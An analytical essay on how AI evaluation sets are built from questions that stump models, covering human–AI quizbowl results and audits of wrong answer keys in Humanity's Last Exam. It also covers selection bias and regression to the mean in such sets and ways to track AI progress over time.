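These systems were weaker than the best that AI companies offered in 2025. Contestants built them from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. None used o1, which Humanity's Last Exam had already included in its model check in 2024. The tournaments therefore probably understate what AI could do at the time, at least on questions that reward longer reasoning.

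### When AI advice misled people

AI suggestions sometimes moved a team away from the right answer. QANTA describes a bonus part that asked which capital lies closest to a certain place. The answer was Luxembourg City, but teams that had been discussing Luxembourg switched to the AI suggestions, Bonn and Brussels. Another part asked about Bruegel's painting *Peasant Wedding*, and the answer was "bowls". Teams were already wrongly considering pies, and AI systems confidently suggested pies or loaves of bread, which made it harder for the teams to correct their mistake.

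*AI, Take the Wheel* reports that people who started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI suggestion 1.5% of the time. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 610 answers that were right at first, teams lost about nine of them this way. They made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer when an AI system had the right one, in 3.7% of the cases where it was possible. Both rates are small compared with the gain from 42.6% to 81.4%.

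Teams were more likely to settle on a wrong answer when two of the three answers shared the same mistake. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, people abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. When one AI system repeated the people's mistake and the other was right, the team failed to switch to the right answer about 60% of the time.

Across the tournaments, the AI systems' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at showing who was right when people and AI disagreed. For example, when a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI system said carbon with 93% confidence and another said nitrogen with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen and correctly kept it.

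Teams seemed to learn which AI systems to trust. When the systems disagreed, the share of cases in which teams found the right answer rose from 27% to 88% over the rounds. But each round had a different theme, so some of that improvement may have come from easier choices.

### The computer track

QANTA also ranks AI systems separately from the matches. QANTA's *Computer Rules* for 2026 award 10 points for a correct answer to a pyramidal question, plus 3, 2 or 1 if the system commits to it in the first, second or third quarter. Committing correctly at the first opportunity earns 2 more. A bonus part is worth 3.33 points.

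Extra points for answering early give a system much less reason to hurry than a live opponent does. A system that is certain to know the answer by the end can wait and earn 10 points. Committing to an answer in the first quarter earns 13 if it is right, so the system should do so only if it is at least 77% sure. At the first opportunity, worth 15 points, it should be at least 67% sure.

There are classes for systems of up to 500 MB and up to 6 GB, and a heavyweight class without a fixed limit. QANTA reduces a system's points V according to its size S and the limit C for its class:

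V′ = V(1 − S/C)

In the 6 GB class, a 3 GB system that earns 80 points has its score reduced to 40, while a 1 GB system that earns 60 points has its score reduced to 50 and wins. The larger system would need to earn 100 points to tie. A system that uses the full 6 GB scores zero however well it plays. This scoring rewards efficiency, the theme of the workshop that hosted the contest, but the winner may be much less capable than the best entrant. It is also unclear what value C would have for heavyweights.

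QANTA also bans calls to external services during evaluation, which would exclude commercial models that can't be downloaded, but some of these models took part anyway. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes an entry that used GPT-4.1-mini for tossups and GPT-4.1 for bonuses through QANTA's hosted platform. Contestants had already used both models in 2025. Other entries on QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* have names that suggest small open models, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5. The 2026 leaderboard therefore shows little about the strongest models of that year.

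### Results from 2026

Das and Provath's entry leads the overall leaderboard with 0.402. That is the sum of its scores for tossups (0.238) and bonuses (0.164), so this ranking does not include the size deduction. They report a lead of 0.032 over the next system, but the leaderboard lists another at 0.377, so the lead is 0.025. Other entrants score slightly higher on tossups or bonuses alone.

For tossups, the leaderboard awards 1 point for a correct answer and deducts half a point for a wrong one, so the simple break-even probability is again 1/3. Das and Provath told their system to buzz only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. In a small trial, lower thresholds had produced too many early mistakes, such as confusing Frodo with Bilbo or Nick Carraway with Jay Gatsby. Even with the strict threshold, only 72.5% of the system's buzzes were right. Its stated confidence was therefore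 at least 17 percentage points too high, which made a threshold far above break-even a sensible correction.

No people played against the systems to produce these scores. For tossups, QANTA compares each system's buzzes with recordings of when people buzzed. For bonuses, it measures how much a system's suggestions improve the accuracy of a simulated player, GPT-4o-mini. Das and Provath describe their system's 33.8% adoption rate as the share of suggestions that human participants accepted, but according to the leaderboard's manual, GPT-4o-mini accepted them.

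Their system answered 89.1% of the bonus parts correctly, compared with 59.2% for AI systems at the 2025 tournaments. This difference doesn't show that AI improved by 30 points in a year, because the questions behind the 2026 score may have been easier. In 2025, QANTA ranked entries on ordinary tournament questions before testing them on harder ones in live play, and it may have done the same in 2026. The leaderboard also combines results for questions with and without images, so it can't show whether images made questions harder for AI.

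Bad advice harmed the simulated player too. An entry apparently based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 53.6% of the parts right, but its suggestions lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 14 percentage points.

QANTA scheduled tournaments with human teams for 27 and 28 June 2026. Its workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, was also due to include a half-hour live contest on 11 July, followed by results and awards, according to EMM-QA's *Efficient Multimodal Question Answering*. As of early October, QANTA does not appear to have published results from any of these matches, so the 2025 tournaments remain its most recent public evidence of how people and AI systems compare in live play.

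## What happens when questions are chosen because a model failed

Organisers of these contests mostly keep or reward only questions that the target model gets wrong. Automatic scoring also counts a failure when the official answer is wrong, or when the model slips on something it nearly always gets right, so such cases build up in the questions that organisers keep. The resulting set is also harder for the target model than for competing models.

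### Wrong answer keys pile up

Suppose a contest receives 1,000 entries, and 20 of them (2%) have a wrong answer key. The model answers 90% of the 980 sound questions correctly, so it fails 98. On the other 20, even a right answer counts as a failure. The organisers keep the 118 questions the model failed, and 20 of those (17%) are faulty.

The problem gets worse as models improve, because real failures become rarer while the number of wrong keys stays the same:

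| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Real failures | False failures | Faulty share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 784 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 97% | 29 | 20 | 40% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

If e is the share of entries with a wrong key and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the faulty share of the kept set is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

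Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong multiplies the odds that a question is faulty by 1/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. The factor is 10 for a model with 90% accuracy and about 33 for one with 97%.

The formula assumes that the model never matches a wrong answer key and that nobody corrects the keys afterwards. In practice, the model sometimes matches a wrong key because it shares the writer's misconception, and the faulty question is then excluded.

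Humanity's First Exam is near the bottom of the table because the best models got 96% to 98% of its questions right on a single try. Everyday questions are easier to check, but even if only 0.5% of entries have a wrong answer key, keeping only the questions that a model with 97% accuracy fails produces a set in which 14% are faulty.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several groups have checked the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, so we can compare this arithmetic with a real case. The organisers audited two samples before release. Students from leading American universities solved the sampled questions in full, and organisers, writers and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed. The first audit exposed typical faults, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised similar questions and drew a new sample for the second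 audit.

After releasing Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers ran a bug bounty in which anyone could report errors. It lasted until 21 March 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, and the organisers checked every report themselves. A bounty removes errors but doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many questions the participants examined. It probably also finds some errors more readily than others. People who study a model's failures will notice when the model was right and the answer key was wrong, but they have little reason to look at questions where the model and the key share a mistake.

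FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published its own audit later in 2025, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the figure at about 29% and counts misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

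The largest check comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through all 2,500 questions and repaired those they could.

| Audit | Questions | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, second audit before release | 200 or 300 | Students solved each question, writers could reply | 15.4% disagreement |
| FutureHouse | 321 on chemistry and biology, text only | AI literature search and independent experts | About 30% contradicted, 50% supported, 20% open to interpretation |
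| Organisers, recheck after FutureHouse | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Several reviewers, writers could reply | About 18% disagreement |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models, in-house experts | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The organisers' own figure of 15.4% is less exact than it looks. Phan and colleagues give the sample size as 300, while *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives it as 200. No whole number of questions out of 200 or 300 comes to 15.4%, so the organisers presumably weighted the result or left some questions out. With a random sample of 200, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

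FutureHouse's figure is for two subjects in which experts often disagree, so it does not apply to the mathematics questions that make up much of the exam. The organisers rechecked similar subjects and got 18%. They say the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They have a good argument for using several reviewers, because in some cases only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the official answer.

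Their other explanations are weaker. Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders often can't verify from the literature. That may explain the disagreement, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But the organisers' call had asked for unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept, so a reviewer who looked for one was applying the organisers' own standard.

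Zhai and colleagues left only 27% of the questions unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. Many of the 1,143 revised questions needed repairs only to the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. They classed another 689 as uncertain, often because checking them would have taken specialist knowledge or sources they didn't have. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a sound question about poetry could easily have been classed as uncertain.

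Some of the faults they describe are plain mistakes. One chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, which made its conditions impossible to satisfy. Others are closer to differences of opinion. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so Zhai and colleagues changed the key. An engineer could defend the original answer, but answering "1" was not evidence of a gap in a model's knowledge.

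The audit results are consistent with this arithmetic but don't prove it. About 19% of the logged attempts passed the model check. If questions with wrong answer keys always pass, only about 3% of attempts would need to be faulty for 15% of the accepted questions to be faulty. That rate is believable for experts writing about their own research. But the attempts include repeated drafts, and reviewers removed some errors, so the true rate before filtering may have been quite different.

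Hard questions are also prone to errors for reasons unrelated to selection. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set written by specialists.

Wrong keys also limit how high a model should score. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that knew every answer would get about 85%. A model that answered 90% of the sound questions would have about 210 real failures and 385 false ones, so most of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the exam. A score well above 90% would suggest that the model had seen the official answers.

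### Corrected questions turned out easier

Sound questions got into the exam because they were hard for the models of 2024, but even an easy question got in if its answer key was wrong. If the selection argument is right, the faulty questions should therefore be easier than the rest once corrected. We can check this with the scores from Zhai and colleagues.

Zhai and colleagues ran leading models of the time five times on each text-only question, before and after the corrections. They report separate results for the questions whose text or answer they had changed. The corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 29.9 points on the changed questions and by 7.8 points on the whole set, so we can estimate that the changed questions make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of the changes only fixed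 notation, so the share of wrong answer keys is lower than 26%.

The last column of this table is an estimate based on that 26%. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Whole set, before and after | Changed questions, before and after | Rest of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 → 48 | 19 → 49 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 → 47 | 20 → 50 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 → 43 | 14 → 52 | 40 |
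| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 → 39 | 14 → 48 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30 → 38 | 14 → 48 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 → 36 | 8 → 47 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 → 29 | 8 → 43 | 24 |

All seven models did better on the corrected questions than on the rest, as predicted. The difference was tiny for Gemini 3 Pro and 19 points for Grok 4.1 Fast.

There are other possible explanations. Zhai and colleagues used AI models' answers as part of their evidence and looked closely at questions where the models and the key disagreed. This may have moved some keys towards what models tend to say. It also made them less likely to find wrong keys that the models agreed with, so their corrections were bound to raise scores more than lower them. The rest of the set includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys. The true scores may therefore lie between the "before" and "after" columns.

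The corrections didn't reverse the order of any two models, so the wrong answer keys make little difference when choosing the best of these seven. They matter more when estimating how much these models can't yet do.

Errors in the answer key also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, apparently because it had often been confident in correct answers that the key marked wrong. Organisers could start by rechecking questions where several models confidently give the same answer and the key has a different one. A person still has to decide which answer is right, because the models may share a mistake.

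### Chance failures pile up

Now suppose all the answer keys are correct. A contest has 1,000 questions, and the model has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 500 correctly and a 20% chance on each of the other 500. Its expected accuracy is 55%.

The organisers try each question once and keep the failures. On average they keep 50 of the easier questions and 400 of the harder ones. By construction the model has scored zero on these 450. But if they run the same model again, it will answer about 45 of the 50 and 80 of the 400 correctly:

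(45 + 80) / 450 ≈ 28%

Someone who compared the two runs would see a rise from 0% to 28%, even though the model had not changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, the tendency of results chosen for being extreme to be less extreme the next time.

If the organisers require two failures, they keep about 5 easier questions and 320 harder ones, and the score on a further run is about 21%. Requiring three failures brings it down to 20%. It can't fall any further, however many failures they require, because 20% is the model's real ability on the harder questions. In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a question, the expected score after k failures is

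Σ p(1 − p)ᵏ / Σ (1 − p)ᵏ

with both sums taken over all the questions originally submitted. If p is 0.2 for every question, the result is 20% whatever k is. Repeated tries remove questions that failed by bad luck, but they don't make the remaining ones any harder.

In Humanity's Last Exam the rebound was small. The models used to check the questions still scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished exam. The organisers attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that models got right in this way, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. That warning seems right, because a new model that scored 6% in early 2025 might have been no better than the models the writers had beaten. By the time GPT-5 reached 25%, a rebound of this size could explain only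 a minor part of the score.

Chance failures matter much more when the model rarely fails. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering each of 980 everyday questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of 20 others, for an overall accuracy of 97%. If it tries each question once, it fails about 28, including about 10 by chance. It would get 41% of those 28 right on a rerun. If the organisers retest the model and keep only the questions it fails twice, they remove nearly all the chance failures and lose only a few of the real weak points, which leaves about 16 questions.

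### The target model looks worse than its rivals

The third problem is that keeping only the questions one model failed can make a weaker model look better, even with perfect answer keys and no randomness. Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 600. Both fail 200 of them, A alone fails another 100, and B alone fails another 200. If the organisers keep A's 300 failures, A scores zero on the new set, while B scores 33% because it answers the 100 that only A missed.

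How far the ranking shifts depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If B had failed every question that A failed, both would score zero. Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Samuel Bowman, a co-author of that paper, also criticised this way of building test sets in work with George Dahl the same year.

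Phang and colleagues mostly worked with existing questions, because paying people to write a new set against each of 18 models would have cost too much. They took four standard sets and used an algorithm called AFLite to delete the questions that were easy for a chosen target model. It works in three steps:

1. The target model turns each question into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text.
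2. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only these numbers.
3. It deletes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until a round removes very few.

The researchers repeated this with each model as the target, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. Filtering with a stronger target left questions that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

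The rankings became unstable. Filtering with strong models scrambled the order on MNLI and a similar set, SNLI. On two sets of commonsense questions, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the target. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and a few lucky answers can change the order. Either way, organisers shouldn't rely on a ranking from such a set.

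When the researchers used a model to filter questions, that model usually fell several places in the ranking. None rose, and the weakest models kept their places only because they were already at the bottom. The ranked version of each model had the same initial training as the version used for filtering, but the researchers had trained the two separately for the task. Filtering with a model therefore also puts closely related models at a disadvantage, and these could include the next version of a commercial system.

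Filtering also selected questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the target model, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Wrong answer keys build up in a similar way, but the official answer to a disputed question may be one of two reasonable ones. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human labels for such questions and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide.

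They also looked at two sets that people had written with a model in the loop, which are closer to a question-writing contest. In ANLI, writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. On those later rounds, most models did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse, which suggests that writers had steered the questions towards its particular mistakes. On AdversarialQA, a set of questions about short passages, all the models did worse, but the stronger ones still scored higher than the weaker ones.

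Human writers had targeted only two of the models in the study, so Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about written questions. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and they didn't test GPT-3 or similar models. The study gives organisers good reason to look for this bias, but doesn't show how large it is for current models.

### Do failures carry over to other models?

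A question that stumps one model is more informative if it also stumps others, because otherwise it only reveals a quirk of that one model.

Carry-over was uneven in the 2018 and 2023 contests, where many questions fooled one kind of system but not another. Humanity's Last Exam did better. Phan and colleagues tested four models that had not taken part in the check alongside four that had:

| Model | In the check? | Accuracy |
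|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text only) | No | 13.4% |

Grok 2 did about as badly as GPT-4o, although question writers didn't have to beat it. The bias against the target models therefore seems to have been a few percentage points at most. There is also little sign of a bias against other models from the same companies. OpenAI had made four of the six models used to check text-only questions, but its o3-mini got the highest score in the table.

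Carry-over was so strong here partly because a question that stumps models from three companies is more likely to be hard for AI in general than one that stumps a single model. The exam also tested expert knowledge that these models mostly lacked, rather than using wordings that confused them. Wrong answer keys contributed too, because they cause nearly every model to be marked wrong, including better models if they are more likely to give the right answer. Some of the apparent agreement between the models may therefore come from their giving the same answer to questions with wrong keys.

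The questions' difficulty carried over much less to later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40% on the text-only questions without any corrections. Claude 4 Sonnet, however, scored 7.8%, slightly below o1. The makers of these later models had access to the questions, so the scores may partly reflect contamination.

Two models could both score 40% by answering the same questions correctly or largely different ones, so average scores don't show how far failures carry over from one model to another. To measure this directly, researchers need to know which questions each model failed. Stanford AIMS Lab has published such data for 19 models and 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, though only 39% of the model-question combinations have a result. For each pair of models, a researcher could compare how often the second fails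 questions that the first failed with how often it fails overall, ideally using only questions with verified answer keys. Even then, the whole exam consists of questions that models had already failed in 2024, so the result would not show how far failures carry over in an ordinary set of questions.

### Remedies

Checking each question against models from different companies reduces the bias against any one of them and removes many chance failures. It doesn't remove questions with wrong answer keys, and it can increase their share of the kept set. In the example with 1,000 entries, one model with 90% accuracy failed 98 sound questions and was marked wrong on 20 faulty ones. If a second model is equally accurate and its errors are independent, both models fail only about 10 sound questions, but all 20 faulty ones are still kept, so two thirds of the kept set is faulty. If both models fail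 exactly the same questions, the faulty share stays at 17%. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Companies whose models are not used in the check also keep an advantage, as with model B above.

Running the same model again has the same drawback, because the model is marked wrong every time if the answer key is wrong. Repeats also add little if the model gives almost the same response whenever it sees the same text. In that case, a few slightly different wordings of the question make a better test. Whichever method they use, organisers should run the target model again on the finished set and use that result as the baseline. In the example with two groups of 500 questions, later models should have to beat 28% rather than zero.

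**Scoring other models.** Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models rather than judge a set's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. This takes little extra work, since organisers only have to leave some models out of the check that selects questions. Chance failures during selection then don't lower those models' scores. But a left-out model will still lose points when the answer key is wrong, and it may share the target model's weaknesses if the two have similar training. If organisers add it to the next round's check, they will need to find another model to leave out.

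Organisers could build a comparison set by taking a random sample of the entries that pass human review, whether or not a model failed them, and testing every model on it. If model A beats model B on this sample but loses to it on the questions chosen because a model failed, the selection is a likely cause. The sample would also show how common wrong answer keys were before the questions were filtered for model failures. But strong models will answer almost every question in the sample correctly. A model with 97% accuracy would miss about 6 questions out of 200, too few to learn much about what it can't do. The organisers would also have to pay people to review questions they don't intend to use in the main set.

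The best protection against wrong answer keys is to have experts answer the questions without seeing the key. Suppose an expert gets 80% of the sound questions right and matches a wrong key 5% of the time. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the expert and the key agree, the 98 sound questions shrink to about 78 and the 20 faulty ones to 1. The faulty share falls from 17% to just over 1%. For a model with 97% accuracy, the share falls from 40% to 4%.

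Checking an expert exam is expensive. If two people each spent an hour on each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, at $100 an hour, it would cost $500,000, as much as the whole prize pool. Checking everyday questions would cost a small fraction of that, and wrong answer keys accumulate fastest among those questions.

Re-solving also removes sound questions that the expert couldn't answer, and these may be the most interesting ones. Organisers can recover some of them in a second stage, by showing the expert the official answer and explanation and asking the expert to accept them or say what is wrong. This brings back some of the pressure to agree with the official answer, so organisers should record the expert's blind answer first. They should also ask experts not to consult the target model or closely related models, because an expert who copies the model's mistake could cause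 a sound question to be rejected.

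## How contests can track AI progress over time

Even a carefully checked set of stumping questions only shows what the models of one date got wrong. To measure progress, organisers have to repeat part of the work with newer models and keep the rest the same. They have at least four ways to do this:

| Measure | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a frozen contest set | The questions and the answer key | The models, and how much of the set they may have seen |
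| Cost of a new stumping question | The writers' task, rules and tools | The target model and the questions |
| Human–model margin | The questions and the people's answers | The models |
| Reliability on easy questions | The questions, and the demand for a right answer every time | The models |

### Humanity's Last Exam since 2025

The early scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from a question set that was still changing. TechRadar's *Could you pass 'Humanity’s Last Exam'?* reports that GPT-4o scored 3.3% and o1 scored 9.1% on the 3,000 questions used at launch. On the final 2,500 questions they scored 2.7% and 8.0%, presumably because the organisers had removed and replaced some questions. A one-point difference is small next to the later gains, but at launch it was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

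Scores also depend on which questions a model attempts. About 13% of the exam requires looking at an image, so Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) ranks models on the full set and has a separate leaderboard for the text-only questions. A model that got 40% of the text questions right and 20% of the image questions would score about 37% on the full set.

Tools such as web search and code execution usually raise scores, so the table keeps those results apart too:

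| Period | Full set, no tools | Text-only questions | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1: 8.0% | DeepSeek-R1: 8.5%; o3-mini: 13.4% | OpenAI's deep research: 26% |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5: 25.3%; Gemini 3 Pro: 37.5% | | Gemini 3 Pro: 45.8% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 48.4% | Gemini 3 Pro: 40%; Claude Opus 4.6: 39% | |

Zhai and colleagues measured the 2026 text-only scores before they corrected the answer key. Google published the two 2025 figures for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports the 48.4% simply as Gemini 3's, but the score appears to come from Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer on each question.

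On the full set without tools, the best score in the table rose from 8% to 48% in a little over a year. Mixing scores with and without tools would hide part of that rise. Deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, reached 26% in February 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025). GPT-5 scored 25% without tools that August, so a chart combining the two would show no progress over those six months.

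SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 40–50%, a range wide enough to cover scores both with and without tools. A system with web search can also find parts of the published exam online, possibly with the answers, which wasn't a problem when people wrote the questions.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. With 2,500 questions and a score near 48%, the 95% margin of error is about two points either way. Scale AI accounts for this by setting a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose ranges, including the margin of error, lie entirely above its own. Models scoring 47% and 49% could therefore share first place.

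The organisers also kept a private set of questions to check for overfitting. If a new model scores 48% on the public questions and 40% on the private ones, it may have learned from the public ones, or the private ones may be harder. Organisers can help distinguish these explanations by testing people, or strong models trained before the exam existed, on both sets. If these test-takers also score eight points worse on the private set, the gap is not evidence of overfitting. The models of 2024 also predate the exam, but they scored so low that they could hardly show an eight-point gap.

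By November 2026, the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis was reporting results on a test called HLE-Diamond. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the test and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The name suggests a selected subset, like GPQA Diamond. If so, its scores can't be added to the table above unless somebody runs the older models on that subset. Both leaders are newer than any model in the table, so 48% is probably well below what the best models could score on the full exam by then.

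### The cost of defeating the newest model

A frozen set can't show whether writers would find it harder to stump a new model with new questions. Organisers can measure this directly by recording every attempt. The *yield* is the number of valid stumping questions divided by the number of attempts, and

cost per stumping question = time per attempt / yield

Suppose writers spend 6 minutes on each attempt against an old model and succeed 20% of the time. A valid question that stumps the model then takes them an average of 30 minutes. Against a newer model, they spend 9 minutes on each attempt and succeed 4% of the time, so the average rises to 225 minutes. The success rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the time per successful question is 7.5 times as long because each attempt also takes longer.

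Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) took an early measurement of this kind in *Adversarial NLI*, the paper that introduced the ANLI dataset. Paid online workers read a short passage and wrote a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify the statement. Other people then checked the statements that had fooled the model. The workers wrote against BERT-Large in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. The researchers also trained the second-round model on questions from the first round, and the third-round model on questions from both earlier rounds.

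| Round | Fooled the model | Fooled it and passed the check | Average tries per success | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Wikipedia passages | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2, Wikipedia passages | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3, mixed passages | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 5.6 minutes |

At a yield of 18.3%, writers should need about 5.5 tries for each success, not 3.4. The averages probably leave out passages on which the writer never succeeded. Dividing the time per try by the yield instead gives roughly 5 minutes per valid question in the first round and 11 in the second, so the better model about doubled the time needed.

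In the third round, the time writers needed per successful question fell to about 9 minutes, although the model had more training. The researchers had added passages from news, fiction and other sources, which gave writers new ways to confuse the model. On Wikipedia passages alone, the share of attempts that succeeded fell again, from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the time per successful question stayed at about 11 minutes because writers made each attempt faster. The change in source material made a better-trained model look easier to beat.

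The table also fits the argument in the previous section about faulty questions. In the first round, 62% of the statements that fooled the model passed the check, compared with about half in the second and third rounds.

Facebook's AI researchers then built Dynabench, a website where people could write questions against live models at any time. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues report that people confirmed about a third of examples as model errors in language inference, question answering and judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 44% in detecting hate speech. These figures combine several rounds, so they don't show a trend, and they don't include writing time. The figure for language inference is far above anything in the ANLI table, although it covers largely the same examples. The two papers probably count attempts differently, so comparing their rates requires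 checking what each total includes.

The closest recent figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where 19% of more than 70,000 attempts in 2024 passed the model check. The share that produced valid questions was lower, because many of the questions that passed had other faults. The organisers didn't publish how long the questions took to write, and they haven't repeated the call against newer models under the same rules. If each attempt took half an hour, which is a guess, writers would have spent about 2.6 hours for each question that passed the check.

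### Whose yield is it?

A yield depends on the group of writers as much as on the target model, so it can change even when the model doesn't. It rises when weaker writers get discouraged and drop out, when the editing software improves, or when an AI assistant helps with drafts. It falls when the rules exclude a tactic that used to work or when writers are tired after three hours.

Organisers can partly separate changes in writers' skill from progress in AI by keeping an old model in the contest. They would randomly assign each writer the old or the new model, without saying which, and compare how often writers stump each one. Suppose this year's writers stump the old model in 30% of attempts and the new one in 6%. Next year, a more skilled group stumps the same two models in 45% and 9% of attempts. The rate against the new model rose by half, but in both years it was a fifth of the rate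 against the old one. The comparison works best if skill helps equally against both models, which it may not if writers have spent months using the newer one. The old model must also remain available, which is a reason to choose one that organisers can download and keep.

Small contests produce very rough figures. If 100 attempts yield 4 valid questions, the 95% confidence interval for the yield runs from about 1% to 10%. At 9 minutes per attempt, the average time per valid question could be anywhere from an hour and a half to almost 14 hours.

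What if nobody succeeds? If the true yield is y, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − y)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of y that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − y)ⁿ = 0.05, so y = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 100 failed attempts, the yield could be as high as about 3%, and after 300, about 1%. At 9 minutes per attempt, a yield of 1% or less means that a stumping question takes at least 15 hours of work on average.

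This bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If ten writers produce 300 attempts by rewording three ideas each, the effective number of attempts is closer to 30, and the bound would be nearer 10%. Even when the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to the writers who took part and the rules they followed. A specialist in bird anatomy might succeed on her first try even if 300 attempts by quiz players have all failed.

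### Recomputing the human–model margin

Recruiting writers every year is expensive. A cheaper option is to keep the questions and human answers from one contest, run each new model on the same questions, and recompute how far ahead people are.

Sung and colleagues did this with AdvScore, which builds on this margin. They used 9,347 human answers and ten models, adding the models in order of release from 2020 to 2024. The scores of their four question sets tended to fall as models were added. With all ten included, AdvQA, from the 2023 contest, and the 2018 quizbowl questions still had positive scores, while FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores.

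People kept an advantage on the quizbowl questions even though these are three years older than the FM2 claims, so age alone doesn't explain how quickly a set stops working. The quizbowl writers tried to beat a computer while keeping questions fair for people, whereas the FM2 writers earned points when other people struggled. AdvQA's high score is less surprising, because the newest models in the comparison came out only about a year after its questions.

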